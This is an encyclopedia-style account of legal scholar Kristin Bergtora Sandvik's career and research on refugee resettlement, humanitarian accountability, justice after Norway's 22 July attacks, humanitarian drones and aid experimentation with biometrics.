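# Kristin Bergtora Sandvik: career and work on law, humanitarian aid and technology

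## Training, posts and research networks

Kristin Bergtora Sandvik is a Norwegian legal scholar who studies how law and technology work in wars, refugee crises and the aftermath of terror attacks. She is professor of sociology of law at the University of Oslo and also worked at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) from 2009 to 2025. Much of her writing is about what happens when aid organisations use drones, fingerprint scanners and, lately, generative AI in emergencies. According to her author page at The Cipher Brief, she is widely recognised among humanitarians for her "critical engagement with humanitarian technology". In her member profile at the International Humanitarian Studies Association (IHSA), she describes herself as a "socio-legal scholar, humanitarian ethics practitioner, and technology critic".

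### Sociology of law and humanitarian studies

Sociology of law is the study of how law works in practice: who uses it, how, and with what effects. A doctrinal legal scholar studies what a rule means and how a court should apply it, and might ask who counts as a refugee under the 1951 Refugee Convention. A sociologist of law might ask how a caseworker decides which applicants to believe, a question that takes fieldwork to answer. Sandvik has relied mostly on interviews, observation and close reading of documents, but according to the University of Oslo, she has also directed projects with household surveys and statistical comparison.

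Humanitarian action means assistance and protection for people facing war, disaster or displacement. Most of it comes from UN agencies, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The people who receive aid have little power over those who provide it; a refugee, for example, cannot vote out the agency that runs the camp. This is why Sandvik's titles so often include the word "accountability", which means the duty of those who hold power to explain their actions to the people affected and to answer for harm.

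She has studied the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) more closely than any other agency. In many countries, UNHCR registers refugees and decides who qualifies as one. It also puts some of them forward for resettlement, which means moving from the country where they sought refuge to a third country that agrees to admit them.

Aid agencies commonly profess "do no harm", the principle that aid must not expose people to further danger or abuse of their rights. The principle is hard to apply because every relief operation involves some danger. In *Do no harm*, Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald (2017) therefore distinguish managing risk, which they regard as a core part of humanitarian work, from introducing it.

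In *Bringing Law into the Political Sociology of Humanitarianism*, Lohne and Sandvik (2017) described humanitarian studies, the academic field that covers these subjects, as an interdisciplinary subfield that had emerged over the previous few years. They observed that doctrinal scholars had dominated the study of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Their article sketched what legal sociology could contribute, and most of Sandvik's career has addressed the gap it describes.

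### Education and posts

Sandvik graduated in law from the University of Oslo in 2002 with a master's in women's law, a field that examines how legal rules affect women's lives. She also studied social anthropology there. She then went to Harvard Law School. The University of Oslo lists an LL.M., a one-year master's in law, for 2003 with the note "waived", which presumably means that she went on to the doctorate without receiving the master's.

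Sandvik finished her doctorate in 2008. It was an S.J.D. (Doctor of Juridical Science), a research degree for people who already hold law degrees, unlike the J.D., with which most American lawyers enter practice. Her dissertation, "On the Everyday Life of International Law: Humanitarianism and Refugee-Resettlement in Kampala", draws on fieldwork in the Ugandan capital. PRIO's *Kristin Bergtora Sandvik* lists her as a visiting researcher in 2005 at the Refugee Law Project in Uganda, which gives legal aid to refugees, and as a visiting fellow in 2006 at the Refugee Studies Centre in Oxford.

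PRIO hired her as a senior researcher in 2009, and she later became research professor in humanitarian studies there. In May 2016 she moved to the Department of Criminology and Sociology of Law at the University of Oslo but kept a 20 per cent position at PRIO. She left PRIO in 2025.

Sandvik's University of Oslo profile still lists her as associate professor, which is evidently out of date, while PRIO lists her as "Professor" from 2016. She signed as associate professor in an article with Lohne published on 10 May 2017, but *Do no harm*, which appeared online on 24 October 2017, lists her as "Professor of Sociology of Law". She was most likely promoted between those dates, or slightly before the first, since author notes tend to lag. If so, PRIO's date of 2016 is the year she joined the department. The university's staff directory has since listed her as professor.

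Sandvik is also professor II at the law faculty of the university in Tromsø, in northern Norway, according to the Norwegian publisher Cappelen Damm. A professor II holds a part-time chair, usually a fifth of a full post, alongside a main job elsewhere. The publisher gives no starting date, but its note refers to her PRIO post in the past tense, so it is very unlikely to predate 2025. The note is the latest statement of her position, with her main chair in Oslo and the part-time one in Tromsø.

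### The Norwegian Centre for Humanitarian Studies

Between the two Oslo jobs, Sandvik co-founded the Norwegian Centre for Humanitarian Studies (NCHS), a joint venture of PRIO, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) and the Chr. Michelsen Institute (CMI), a Bergen institute that works on development and human rights. The University of Oslo's profile of Sandvik dates the founding to 2011, while PRIO dates it to 2012. The dates could both be right if planning began in 2011 and work in 2012. Sandvik was director from 2012 to 2016.

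PRIO's *Norwegian Centre for Humanitarian Studies* lists the centre's objectives as producing policy-relevant research, bringing together a critical mass of Norwegian scholars and linking them to networks abroad, serving as a discussion partner for aid organisations, and stimulating public debate. The centre held seminars and an annual conference, gave expert advice, and later produced a podcast, *Talking Humanitarianism*, which had reached 28 episodes by December 2023. Several episodes discussed hard cases in aid ethics, such as whether agencies should keep working in Afghanistan after the Taliban's December 2022 decree against women aid workers. The centre had to both criticise and advise aid organisations, and its people seem to have thought this workable. Alternatives Humanitaires' 2023 interview with Sandvik's successor is titled *Researchers should be in close dialogue with practitioners*.

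That successor was Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert, also of PRIO, who took over in 2016. The leadership was supposed to rotate among the institutes, and in January 2021 it went to CMI. CMI's *Antonio De Lauri takes over as NCHS Director* (2021) announced a four-year term for De Lauri, an anthropologist, with Jumbert as co-director. His term ended early, in 2023, according to CMI's page *Antonio De Lauri*. The centre describes itself as inactive because its funding has ended.

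The centre always depended on project grants. The Research Council of Norway, the state research funder, paid for the first period through a project called "Protection of Civilians: From Principle to Practice" (2012 to 2016). A second grant supported the centre as a research network from 2019 to 2022. CMI's *Research Network on Humanitarian Efforts* gives the aim as strengthening the exchange of information among researchers, policy makers, practitioners and the public. The institutes name no grant for 2017 and 2018. The centre lasted about a decade on these two grants and closed soon after the second ended.

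### Research group and projects

After handing over the centre, Sandvik coordinated PRIO's Humanitarianism Research Group from 2016 to 2021. The group worked closely with the centre but had a more academic purpose, which was to help make humanitarianism a field of study in its own right. It drew on anthropology, history, criminology, geography, law, political theory and several other disciplines. PRIO's *How the humanitarian system changes with new tools* sets out the group's four themes. Three were the changing nature of crises, including urban poverty and climate change; new givers of aid, among them rising powers, diasporas and religious organisations; and power and ethics. The remaining theme, the closest to Sandvik's own work, was the technology on which aid depends, which the group considered basic and "yet understudied".

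Sandvik has led seven projects with funding from the Research Council of Norway. Two of them, the Protection of Civilians project and "Aid in Crisis?", overlapped with the centre. "Aid in Crisis?" dealt with rights-based approaches, which treat aid recipients as holders of rights rather than objects of charity. PRIO noted at the handover in 2016 that she would continue to lead both projects.

The project that did most for her work on technology ran from 2019 to 2023 under the title "Do No Harm: Ethical Humanitarian Innovation and Digital Bodies". (It shares its name with the principle and with the 2017 article.) A digital body is the set of data that stands for a person in aid systems, such as fingerprints, iris scans and health records. As PRIO's *Do No Harm* explains, aid organisations had begun to collect such data with phones, wearable devices and drones, often together with private companies,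 before anyone had fully worked out the ethical problems. The project had four parts:

- the place of data and digital bodies in humanitarian operations
- market logic and the close tracking of individuals
- the links between digitisation and security
- lessons for policy and for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals

The first three parts were meant to produce seven case studies in total. PRIO's partners were the humanitarian institute at the University of Manchester, the University of Copenhagen, and the labs of the Start Network, an alliance of aid NGOs. PRIO has also publicised a report's finding that "do no digital harm" is now an important humanitarian imperative. This is weak evidence of influence, because the project had contributed to the report.

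Sandvik's second large project, LAW22JULY: RIPPLES, was outside the field of aid and ran from 2020 to 2025. It examined what legal responses do to rebuild a society's security after an attack like that of 22 July 2011, when Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway. According to PRIO's *LAW22JULY*, nobody had studied these responses beyond the criminal trial. The researchers looked at the rebuilding of the city, welfare and compensation, and the resilience of the rule of law, and made comparisons with the attacks in Manchester in 1992, 1996 and 2017. The project began as an initiative of the Oslo law faculty, and its team included lawyers, criminologists and philosophers from the university, PRIO and Oslo Metropolitan University. *Law after July 22, 2011* (Sandvik, Ikdahl and colleagues, 2022) sets out the research agenda for survivors, memorials and reconstruction. Since 2023 Sandvik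 has extended the work to the attack of 25 June 2022 on Oslo's Pride celebrations.

Sandvik also leads a project with Peter Scharff Smith, a colleague at Oslo, on legal regulation in an era of deglobalisation, which covers technology, migration, democracy and war. Her smaller projects include an initiative on the pets of Ukrainian refugees and, since 2021, an annual symposium on Sámi law.

### Collaborators

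Sandvik has published much of her work with others. The bibliography in PRIO's *Kristin Bergtora Sandvik* lists 201 items, many of them short pieces for general readers.

Jumbert, Sandvik's successor at the centre, is a specialist in international relations who studies Europe's borders and the humanitarian language around them. She and Sandvik edited a book on drones. In 2023 they published a commentary on AI in aid and, with Mathias Hatleskog Tjønn, a study of how Norway's refugee crisis came to look like chaos.

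Sandvik has worked with Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a senior researcher at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, on UNHCR and the harm that new technology can do to refugees. Jacobsen edited a book on UNHCR with Sandvik, took part in the Do No Harm project, and co-wrote the 2017 article with Sandvik and Sean Martin McDonald. The Centre for Military Studies' *New article* (2017) describes McDonald as a fellow at Stanford's Digital Civil Society programme. McDonald, Sandvik and Jacobsen then wrote an essay for a wider audience, *From Principle to Practice* (2017), which warned that aid technology may do more harm than good where nobody has methods to measure success and failure.

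Kjersti Lohne was a postdoctoral fellow at the Oslo law faculty when she and Sandvik wrote their 2017 article on legal sociology. They have since written about digital tools in the struggle against wartime sexual violence and about the aftermath of 22 July. Kristoffer Lidén, a senior researcher at PRIO, took part in the Do No Harm and 22 July projects, and wrote with Sandvik in 2023 on generative AI as a problem of accountability. He also led a PRIO project on the ethics of humanitarian negotiation. Sandvik had earlier worked with the Colombian legal scholar Julieta Lemaitre on how women displaced by Colombia's armed conflict organised and used the law.

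In June 2023, Sandvik, Jacobsen, Jumbert and Lidén sat on a PRIO panel about who bears responsibility for the risks of digital aid. The same small group appears across the centre, the projects and the books.

### Teaching and advisory work

Sandvik teaches sociology of law, research methods and ethics at the University of Oslo, along with two courses on technology, "Robot Regulation" and "Legal Technology: Artificial Intelligence and Law". She advises scientific projects and international aid projects on ethics. PRIO lists her as a member of the independent ethics advisory board of the Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme that combined neuroscience and computing. It also lists her on the editorial board of the academic journal *Security Dialogue*.

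### Books

- *UNHCR and the Struggle for Accountability* (2016), which Sandvik edited with Jacobsen, examines technology, law and results-based management in the refugee agency.
- *The Good Drone* (2017), which she edited with Jumbert, is about the use of drones for benevolent ends, aid included.
- *Humanitarian Extractivism: The Digital Transformation of Aid* (2023), for which she is the sole author, is about data collection in aid.
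- *Etter 22. juli. Overgangsrettferdighet og terror* ("After 22 July: Transitional Justice and Terror", 2026), a volume under the editorship of Lohne and others, appears in PRIO's list of Sandvik's publications.

While still at PRIO, Sandvik announced that her next book would be on humanitarian regulation.

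## How law works in emergencies

### Who gets resettled

Sandvik's research on law in emergencies began in Kampala, where she studied refugees who hoped for resettlement and the UNHCR officers who handled their cases. Resettlement is highly valuable to refugees because it normally brings permanent residence, often in a rich country, but nobody has a right to it. PRIO's *Refugee Resettlement as Humanitarian Governance* points out that international refugee law does not codify resettlement and that states usually present it at home as a gesture of goodwill.

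Refugees cannot apply for resettlement. Nakueira, in *Unpacking Vulnerability* (2020), describes what happens instead, from seven months of fieldwork in 2017 and 2018 in Nakivale, a rural settlement of more than 100,000 refugees in southwestern Uganda:

1. A refugee takes a problem, such as a threat or an untreated illness, to an aid agency, which records it on its own form.
2. If the case seems to fit UNHCR's criteria, a protection officer may recommend resettlement. Only some agencies can do so, and the officer may choose counselling or a referral instead.
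3. UNHCR submits the case to a country that has places.
4. That country decides whether to admit the refugee, and how many relatives. Some refugees who get as far as an interview never leave.

The criteria cover refugees who need legal or physical protection, survivors of violence and torture, people with illnesses that can't be treated in Uganda, "women at risk" (such as single mothers), the elderly, and those with little prospect of integrating locally. Nakueira thinks most refugees in the settlement could meet at least one criterion, although the list leaves out some serious dangers.

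Far more refugees need resettlement than there are places for them. UNHCR expected 153,000 refugees in Uganda to need resettlement in 2019, out of about 1.35 million on its register in January 2018. By the end of August 2018 it had submitted 2,937 cases against a target of 5,426, and 1,787 refugees had left. Resettlement was limited both by foreign quotas and by UNHCR's lack of staff to prepare enough cases. Worldwide, UNHCR (2026) forecasts that 2.4 million refugees will need resettlement in 2027. The United States had admitted just over 10,000 refugees in fiscal 2026 by mid-August, down from about 38,000 in fiscal 2025, according to *Refugee admissions to the U.S. are dropping sharply in Trump's second term* (Dayak, 2026).

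With resettlement places this scarce, a great deal depends on who counts as eligible. The main text on eligibility is UNHCR's *Resettlement Handbook*, an example of soft law, meaning guidelines, handbooks and standards that steer conduct without being legally binding. Even a refugee who meets all the criteria has no claim that a court would enforce. The first full revision of the handbook since the 2004 edition sets out standard methods for identifying needs. It also gathers other soft law, such as the UNHCR Executive Committee's conclusions on women and girls at risk.

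### Formal, informal and illegal dealings

UNHCR regularised resettlement to make selection uniform. *Blurring Boundaries* (Sandvik, 2011) uses ethnographic research in Kampala to argue that this led to greater diversity instead. Refugees and officers drew on legal and bureaucratic norms from several levels at once, and the struggle over resettlement places combined formal, informal and illegal dealings. Scholars call this legal pluralism, where several sets of norms operate in the same place and no single one settles the matter.

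Sandvik also considered this diversity intrinsic to soft law. On this view, when local practice falls short of the handbook, the international community pays for better implementation, which presumably adds further norms, and so reform continues.

Nakueira's material from Nakivale shows how formal, informal and illicit dealings differ. The formal kind is the official procedure. Informally, refugees took their troubles to one agency after another and reworded them to fit each agency's forms, which did not necessarily involve lying. Others bought supporting documents on an illicit market. Nakueira warns that a forged document does not prove that a claim is false, because the sellers also preyed on refugees with genuine cases.

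Many refugees in Nakivale also believed that places were for sale. Some who thought they qualified did not try, because they had no money for a bribe. Suspicion grew when UNHCR posted the names of Congolese Tutsi on its notice boards. Their surnames sounded Rwandan, and other refugees concluded that Rwandans were taking places meant for Congolese. A UNHCR official told Nakueira that the agency could not reveal some information about selection, since much of it was at the discretion of the receiving countries. Nakueira treats the bribery stories as allegations, but even a false rumour can affect who gets a place if it makes eligible people give up.

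This later fieldwork supports Sandvik's description better than her explanation. It found the same mixture of dealings in a rural settlement years later. It is harder to say whether the handbook and its reforms caused this mixture, since people would probably pay for something so scarce under any rules. Comparing Kampala before and after the reform would help settle this.

Nakueira regards the procedural ambiguities as only part of the problem and puts more weight on the definition of vulnerability and the agencies' incentives. Donors pay an agency to protect refugees in Uganda, and when it recommends resettlement it in effect admits that it cannot protect the refugee there. She concludes that aid offices act as a first border for the rich countries.

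### Suffering and credibility

Until fairly recently, African refugees had almost no access to resettlement in the West. Sandvik's *A Legal History* (2010) traces how that changed. She argued that quotas and changes in domestic law could not fully explain the shift, and that UNHCR and its donors also had to start seeing African refugees as people with individual legal problems.

Drawing on Sandvik's later work, Nakueira describes an older view among officials that African refugees were too numerous, dispersed and poor for individual assessment, and needed emergency relief more than legal protection. Officials also assumed that refugees would blend easily into any neighbouring African country. When anyone did consider resettling Africans overseas, the criteria were education and skills, and African leaders objected to losing their elites.

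The reforms that began in the mid-1990s added new grounds for inclusion, with an emphasis on suffering. Sandvik read the change both as a more inclusive humanitarianism and as part of the global management of migration. The two readings are compatible, because a programme that admits a few people on the basis of their suffering also lets states choose who comes.

Once suffering is the test, someone has to measure it. Sandvik (2009), in *Flyktningkvinnen som rettslig aktør*, examined how UNHCR selected "women at risk" in Kampala, and how ideas about gender identity, suffering and credibility shaped the encounter between the women and the officers. A woman had to have suffered in a way that the category recognised, and she had to convince the officer of it. In *The physicality of legal consciousness* (2009), Sandvik stressed that legal bureaucrats, not judges or therapists, determine "the adequate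 threshold of suffering". (Legal consciousness is the term for how ordinary people understand the law and act on it.)

*Navigating promising victimhood*, a study based on interviews with sixteen UNHCR caseworkers in Rwanda, describes how refugees must show not only that they are vulnerable but also that they are likely to integrate. These requirements can conflict. A woman who stresses how badly violence has damaged her may weaken the case that she will cope in a new country.

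Sandvik and Nakueira give different accounts of how UNHCR treated witchcraft. Sandvik wrote that UNHCR recognised it as a security threat, but refugees and some aid workers in Nakivale told Nakueira that it did not count towards resettlement. Suspicion of witchcraft did put people in danger there. In one village, people burned down the house of a woman they suspected of witchcraft, and refugees said the police refused to deal with such cases. Both accounts may be right, because an agency can recognise a threat without making it a ground for resettlement.

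In *Negotiating the Humanitarian Past*, Sandvik (2012) contrasted UNHCR's official files in Kampala with refugees' memories of rejection and mistreatment, which they attached to particular places in the city. Refugees and UNHCR officers competed to define what had happened, but the officers produced the official record.

### Accountability without voters or courts

A refugee who thinks that an officer has wrongly passed her over has few ways to challenge the decision. She cannot vote UNHCR out, and as part of the UN, the agency has immunity in national courts unless the UN waives it. Sandvik and Jacobsen (2016), in *The Humanitarian Quest for Accountability*, see this as a general problem in humanitarian work. Where a state cannot or will not protect civilians, aid organisations step in and govern, although they owe few legal duties to the people they serve. The sector has built its own "accountability-industry",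 but humanitarians complain that it mainly serves donors.

*UNHCR and the Struggle for Accountability* (Sandvik and Jacobsen, 2016) examines UNHCR through its relationships with refugees, host governments, partner organisations, donors, its Executive Committee and the UN General Assembly. These relationships can conflict. During the European refugee crisis, for example, civil society criticised UNHCR for its absence from the Greek islands while the agency was struggling to negotiate access with the Greek authorities.

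The book's other main subject is what the editors call "technologies of accountability", the tools and procedures through which an agency is supposed to answer for its work. They include biometric registration and results-based management (setting targets and measuring whether the organisation reaches them). *UNCHR [sic] and the Struggle for Accountability*, a paper on the same theme, describes how UNHCR began to call itself a human rights organisation around 1993, adopted results-based management in 1998 and started an initiative on standards and indicators in 2002. After that, UNHCR talked less about rights and discussed results in more technical terms.

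The difference matters to refugees. Donors could use Uganda's target of 5,426 submissions to see how far the agency had fallen short in 2018, but the target did not help a refugee whose officer had chosen counselling instead of a submission.

Lohne and Sandvik largely agree with the objection that all this adds bureaucracy without giving refugees a remedy. By their account, worries about unaccountable international bureaucracies grew in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the response was more bureaucracy, in the hope that correct procedure would make the organisations legitimate. Much of the new procedure was soft law. They warn against assuming that soft law is progressive, since people who receive aid rarely take part in drafting it and its informality can weaken firmer obligations.

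Lohne and Sandvik also see a contradiction in rights-based aid. A right normally implies that someone has a duty to fulfil it. Aid organisations describe refugees as having rights but say that the duties fall mainly on states. In a camp that an agency runs because the state is absent or unwilling, a refugee may then have rights but nobody to claim them from. Lohne and Sandvik want research into why humanitarians "seem to live well with this contradiction".

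To answer the objection, Sandvik and Jacobsen propose studying the mechanisms that might bind an organisation, such as internal discipline, fines, contracts, settlements and court cases. This research programme leaves refugees without a remedy for now. In *UNHCR and the complexity of accountability in the global space*, a chapter of the UNHCR book, Kinchin (2016) warns that reforms which ignore the agency's complexity may "say the right thing" but achieve little. Sandvik and Jacobsen speak of "good enough accountability", but concede that people disagree deeply about what it would look like and what anyone would pay for it.

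The clearest examples of aid organisations answering in court are lawsuits brought by their own staff. Sudanese rebels abducted Flavia Wagner, who worked for the American charity Samaritan's Purse, in Darfur in 2010. She sued the charity and its negotiators and settled in 2012, without any admission of liability. Attackers shot Steve Dennis, a Canadian employee of the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), in the Dadaab camp in Kenya in 2012 and held him captive for four days. In November 2015 Oslo District Court found the NRC grossly negligent and awarded him about 5.5 million kroner (roughly $650,000).

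Sandvik (2019) argued in *Humanitarians in court* that the Dennis case turned the "duty of care" to staff from good personnel practice into a legal liability. The judgment came from a district court, so its force as precedent is uncertain. Even so, organisations had to work out what level of insurance was acceptable for staff of many nationalities, and critics feared that home-country standards of liability would make dangerous work impossible. Unlike Dennis, a refugee passed over by UNHCR faces an organisation with UN immunity and has no court willing to hear the claim.

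### From Colombia to Norway

Legal mobilisation means using the law, usually as a group, to press claims. Sandvik studied it with Julieta Lemaitre among displaced women in Colombia. Unlike the refugees in Kampala, these women had fled within their own country, so they could still make claims on their state as citizens.

The 2015 article *Shifting Frames, Vanishing Resources, and Dangerous Political Opportunities* takes its title from three factors that social movement scholars commonly use to explain mobilisation: how a group presents its grievance, what money and support it has, and what openings the political system offers. In Colombia all three were unstable, and an opening could endanger the women who used it. Lohne and Sandvik later cited the article self-critically among socio-legal studies that deal with humanitarian issues but do not examine humanitarianism as a concept.

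Sandvik's research on Norway after the attacks of 22 July 2011 applies the same idea in a far safer setting. A 2026 chapter by Sandvik and Hanna B. Haddeland treats Breivik's trial as the start of the legal response. Disputes followed over memorial sites, the government quarter he had bombed, and compensation and legal counsel for the injured and bereaved. The people who took legal action had quite different motives.

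Memorials were a particular source of conflict. By July 2021 they included a learning centre in the government quarter, a building on the island of Utøya, a thousand iron roses beside Oslo Cathedral and 52 identical stone sculptures around the country, according to PRIO. Residents near the quay facing Utøya sued to stop the national memorial there and lost in 2021. In *Transitional Justice in Post-terror Contexts*, Sandvik (2023) discussed the "ambiguity of litigation" over the memorial. She and Maja Vestad have also written about "micro-memories", the ways families, friends and local communities remember the dead outside the state's programme.

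The perpetrator, Breivik, also sued the state over his prison conditions. He won in part in 2016, lost on appeal the next year, and has since applied for parole. *When Terrorists Mobilize Law* (Sandvik, Houge and Laugerud 2022) discusses what this means for justice and closure. Calling his actions mobilisation stretches the term, since he acts alone, but they show that people whom almost everyone would prefer not to hear from can also use their legal rights.

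### Transitional justice in a stable democracy

Transitional justice refers to the measures a society takes to deal with mass violence or oppression, typically after a war or a dictatorship. They include trials, truth commissions, reparations, memorials and reforms to prevent a recurrence. In *Etter 22. juli. Overgangsrettferdighet og terror* (2026), the editors Kjersti Lohne, Anette Bringedal Houge, Kristoffer Lidén and Sandvik apply the idea to Norway and argue that it also helps to explain justice after terrorism in a democratic state.

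Norway was not in transition, which is an obvious difficulty for this framework. It was a democracy before the attacks and remained one. Transitional justice usually concerns a state that has attacked its citizens or failed to protect them, and the Norwegian state had not attacked its citizens. The Norwegian authorities never described their response as transitional justice. The volume's introduction, *Overgangsrettferdighet etter 22. juli* (2026), notes that the state met an extraordinary attack largely with ordinary measures. It argues that there were still civilian victims and a need for reconciliation, and that the framework draws attention to forms of justice outside the criminal courts.

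In her chapter, Cathrine Holst asks whether the 22 July Commission, the official inquiry, served as a truth commission. According to the summary in *Seeing 22 July through transitional justice* (Lohne, Houge and colleagues, 2026), she finds that it was a fairly normal Norwegian inquiry that helped to consolidate the political community but avoided some of the hardest questions, particularly about security and democracy. Comparing the inquiry with a truth commission makes those avoided questions easier to see, although one could also take its normality as evidence that Norway did not need transitional justice.

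The transitional justice framework therefore seems to fit Norway better as a checklist than as a theory of political change. The term would lose much of its meaning if it covered every public response to a disaster. The case for using it is strongest where the state's own conduct is in question, as with the police response at Utøya, which the Commission sharply criticised. Sandvik has extended the work to a second Norwegian case, the attack of 25 June 2022, which is closer to the Islamist attacks that dominate the international literature on justice after terrorism.

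Reconciliation is the part of the framework that fits least well. Lohne and Houge point out that most definitions expect people to move forward, while some survivors feel that time stopped on the day of the attack. Public opinion also remains divided. Anders Ravik Jupskås compared surveys from before and after the ten-year commemoration in 2021. The view that the attacks were part of a growing anti-Muslim movement overtook the view that they were an attack on democracy as a whole. The most dramatic change was growing support for a third account, which blames Norwegian immigration policy and denies that Breivik was targeting the Labour Party and its youth wing.

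## Drones and experimentation in humanitarian aid

### The humanitarian drone

Sandvik began to write about drones around 2013. The harm drone warfare does to people was well known by then, but in *Relief and Disaster Drones*, Sandvik (2013) noted that there had been much less public discussion of what drones could do for relief work.

A humanitarian drone is an unmanned aircraft used for aid, for example to map damage or carry medical supplies. In *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone*, Sandvik and Lohne (2014) treat it as a "war dividend", something the aid sector gains when surveillance, cargo and even weaponised drones move from the battlefield to the emergency zone.

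Military, commercial and humanitarian drones may be much the same aircraft, so they differ mainly in who flies them and why. *Drones for Good?* (Sandvik, Jumbert and Lohne, 2018) starts from the old idea that drones do the "dull, dirty, and dangerous" jobs. For armies, these jobs are surveillance, targeted killing and cargo delivery. For aid organisations, they are crisis mapping, surveillance, search and rescue, and relief delivery. Commercial drones fly for customers, such as farmers who want their fields mapped.

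Sandvik and Lohne suspected that humanitarian agencies using drones would also adopt military habits. They examined the belief in surgical precision, the logic of targeting, and the effects of working at a distance. For example, an agency that surveys a flooded town from the air may see exactly which roofs are gone but learn very little about what the residents want.

iRevolutions' *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone* (2014), a blog post by a supporter of small aid drones, objected that the article left these out. It maintained that organisations were already using them cheaply and ethically, though it gave little evidence for this. The objection has some force, because a hobbyist's quadcopter is hardly a war dividend. Sandvik and her co-authors later gave small drones more room. They described Typhoon Haiyan, which hit the Philippines in 2013, as the breakthrough for handheld models in aid.

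Humanitarian use of drones grew slowly. In 2016 the Swiss Foundation for Mine Action surveyed people with an interest in the field, and only about one in ten had used drones in humanitarian work. Sixty per cent were positive about them and 22 per cent negative. Sandvik discusses the survey in *The whimper not bang of humanitarian drones*, published by The Cipher Brief. Mapping has been the steadiest use. According to the American Red Cross, the International Organization for Migration has regularly mapped the huge Kutupalong refugee camp in Bangladesh by drone since 2017, and anyone can download the images.

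### How drones got a good name

In 2015 Sandvik and Jumbert asked what drones could do for humanitarianism and how humanitarianism was helping to promote drones. *The Good Drone*, the volume they edited, is mostly about the second question. Manufacturers disliked the press coverage of civilians killed in drone strikes, and they were looking for new customers after cuts to the American defence budget. Aid offered them a market and a better image, and industry lobbyists could now say that drones also save lives.

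The good reputation drones gain from humanitarian work can carry over to other uses. A border agency that describes its drone flights as search and rescue, for example, benefits from the reputation of drones that find earthquake survivors. Jumbert's chapter argues that this happened in the EU, where officials presented border drones as a help to migrants in distress although the project was really about surveillance. Sandvik and Jumbert suggest that advocates of armed drones also borrowed humanitarian language to make war seem "more human". If a weapon is precise and keeps soldiers out of danger, its supporters can call it humane, which makes force easier to justify.

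The UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo acquired a surveillance drone for use against the M23 rebels, who announced the end of their rebellion in November 2013, just as the drone was ready. In 2014 the drone spotted a boat capsizing on Lake Kivu, and peacekeepers went to help. Mission officials repeatedly told this story to the press and to Sandvik and her co-authors. They had less reason to mention a drone crash after which the mission left debris in farmers' fields for eight months and paid compensation very late. NGOs around Goma also complained that local people assumed the drones were there for military purposes.

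The editors hold that drones are "not 'pre-destined' to be good or bad". Bracken-Roche quotes this view in a review also called *The Good Drone* (2018), and finds the book balanced. The book is better on how people talk about drones than on the effects of that talk. Armies have since spent heavily on drones, and the reputation of relief drones probably had little to do with it.

### Autonomous weapons and attacks on civilians

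In May 2014, days before UN experts met on the subject, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Marsh and Sandvik, 2014) discussed mobile weapons that select targets without direct human supervision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit them. The alternative was to regulate their use, as the Geneva Conventions and later treaties do for other conventional weapons. Sandvik and Marsh, a colleague at PRIO, did not choose between a ban and regulation, but they saw one practical advantage in a ban. A treaty can take many years to negotiate, and new inventions could make detailed rules obsolete before anyone signs them.

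They also thought science fiction gave the wrong picture of autonomy, which was arriving in narrow forms, such as a missile that picks its target during a flight of a few seconds. With such a weapon, it is hard to say when a decision is made or whether a human made it. The campaign gave the example of a machine that might not be able to tell a soldier walking forward to surrender from one advancing to attack. A year later, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Sandvik and Lohne (2015) argued against the claim that "robots don't rape".

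On 3 December 2024 Sandvik hosted an online roundtable at PRIO called "The Rise of Drone Wars Against Civilians". The participants were the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Syrian rescuers known as the White Helmets, the research organisation Insecurity Insight, and Faine Greenwood, a consultant on civilian drones. Sandvik (2024) warned in the announcement that drones were becoming a threat to civil society and aid workers.

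The emphasis had changed by 2024, when aid workers were also targets. Earlier writing had mostly treated them as people who might use drones or lend the technology respectability. Concern for civilians was not new, however. In *The Future of Armed Drones*, Sandvik and Suhrke (2013) had already asked how to protect them, and the Norwegian Centre for Humanitarian Studies co-hosted a PRIO seminar on the drone wars in 2017.

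Events explain much of the change. Inter Press Service reported fewer than ten drone incidents a year affecting aid and health work until 2022, then 84 in 2023 and 308 in 2024. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, found that Russian forces had attacked civilians in Kherson province with drones for months, mainly to spread terror, and that this amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Pabst's *Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror* (2026) reports that drones accounted for 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan's war early in 2026, at least 880 people. Just Security's *Drones are changing how wars harm civilians* notes that so many armed groups now fly drones that it is often hard to establish who is responsible. The autonomy that Marsh and Sandvik discussed is now in use too, and GISF, a security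 network for NGOs, lists drones that select their own targets as a danger to aid workers.

*The Good Drone* raised the concern that humanitarian use would improve the reputation of armed drones. In several war zones, armed drones have instead damaged the reputation of all drones, and people on the ground can't be expected to know when a drone is only being used for mapping.

### When innovation is an experiment

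Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald also use drones as one of their cases in *Do no harm*, a 2017 article that sets out the idea of humanitarian experimentation. This is the use of untested technology or methods on people in crisis, usually in the name of innovation.

The authors accept that aid work always involves uncertainty, and that a well-tested vaccine does not become an experiment because a nurse gives it in a war zone. The setting may add risk, but people already know what the vaccine does. An untested method is different because nobody can be sure how it works or how the setting will affect it. Most industries that can harm people on this scale must show that a new product works and assess its dangers before they use it widely. The authors think aid technology has not been held to this requirement.

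They blame the word "innovation" for part of this. People in the sector talk about pilots and test phases, but few would say that they were experimenting on refugees. They connect the practice to colonial powers' use of their subjects to try out unproven technology. British officials in Bengal, for example, used fingerprints to make sure that pensioners collected their money only once. They also distrust the technology industry's advice to "fail fast", because the people harmed by a failure in a refugee camp are seldom the people who caused it.

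The last premise is the most original, since critics usually ask what happens if a technology breaks down. A technology that works perfectly can also do harm. A reliable fingerprint database, for example, is more useful to a hostile government than an unreliable one.

The article describes experimentation as a structured process for testing whether something works, but its cases mostly lacked such a process, so the term fits them awkwardly. In effect, the article criticizes agencies for experimenting badly, without the controls and consent that a proper trial would require.

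### Biometrics, phone records and cargo drones

UNHCR first tried biometric registration in 2002, as a compulsory part of a programme for Afghans returning from Pakistan. By 2017 it had used biometrics, mainly fingerprints and iris scans, at more than 125 sites. In Kenya, network faults delayed or cancelled food distribution in the camps, and technical errors left some refugees "inactivated" or "pending" in the system, which complicated their access to aid. A false match can also deny help to a genuine refugee.

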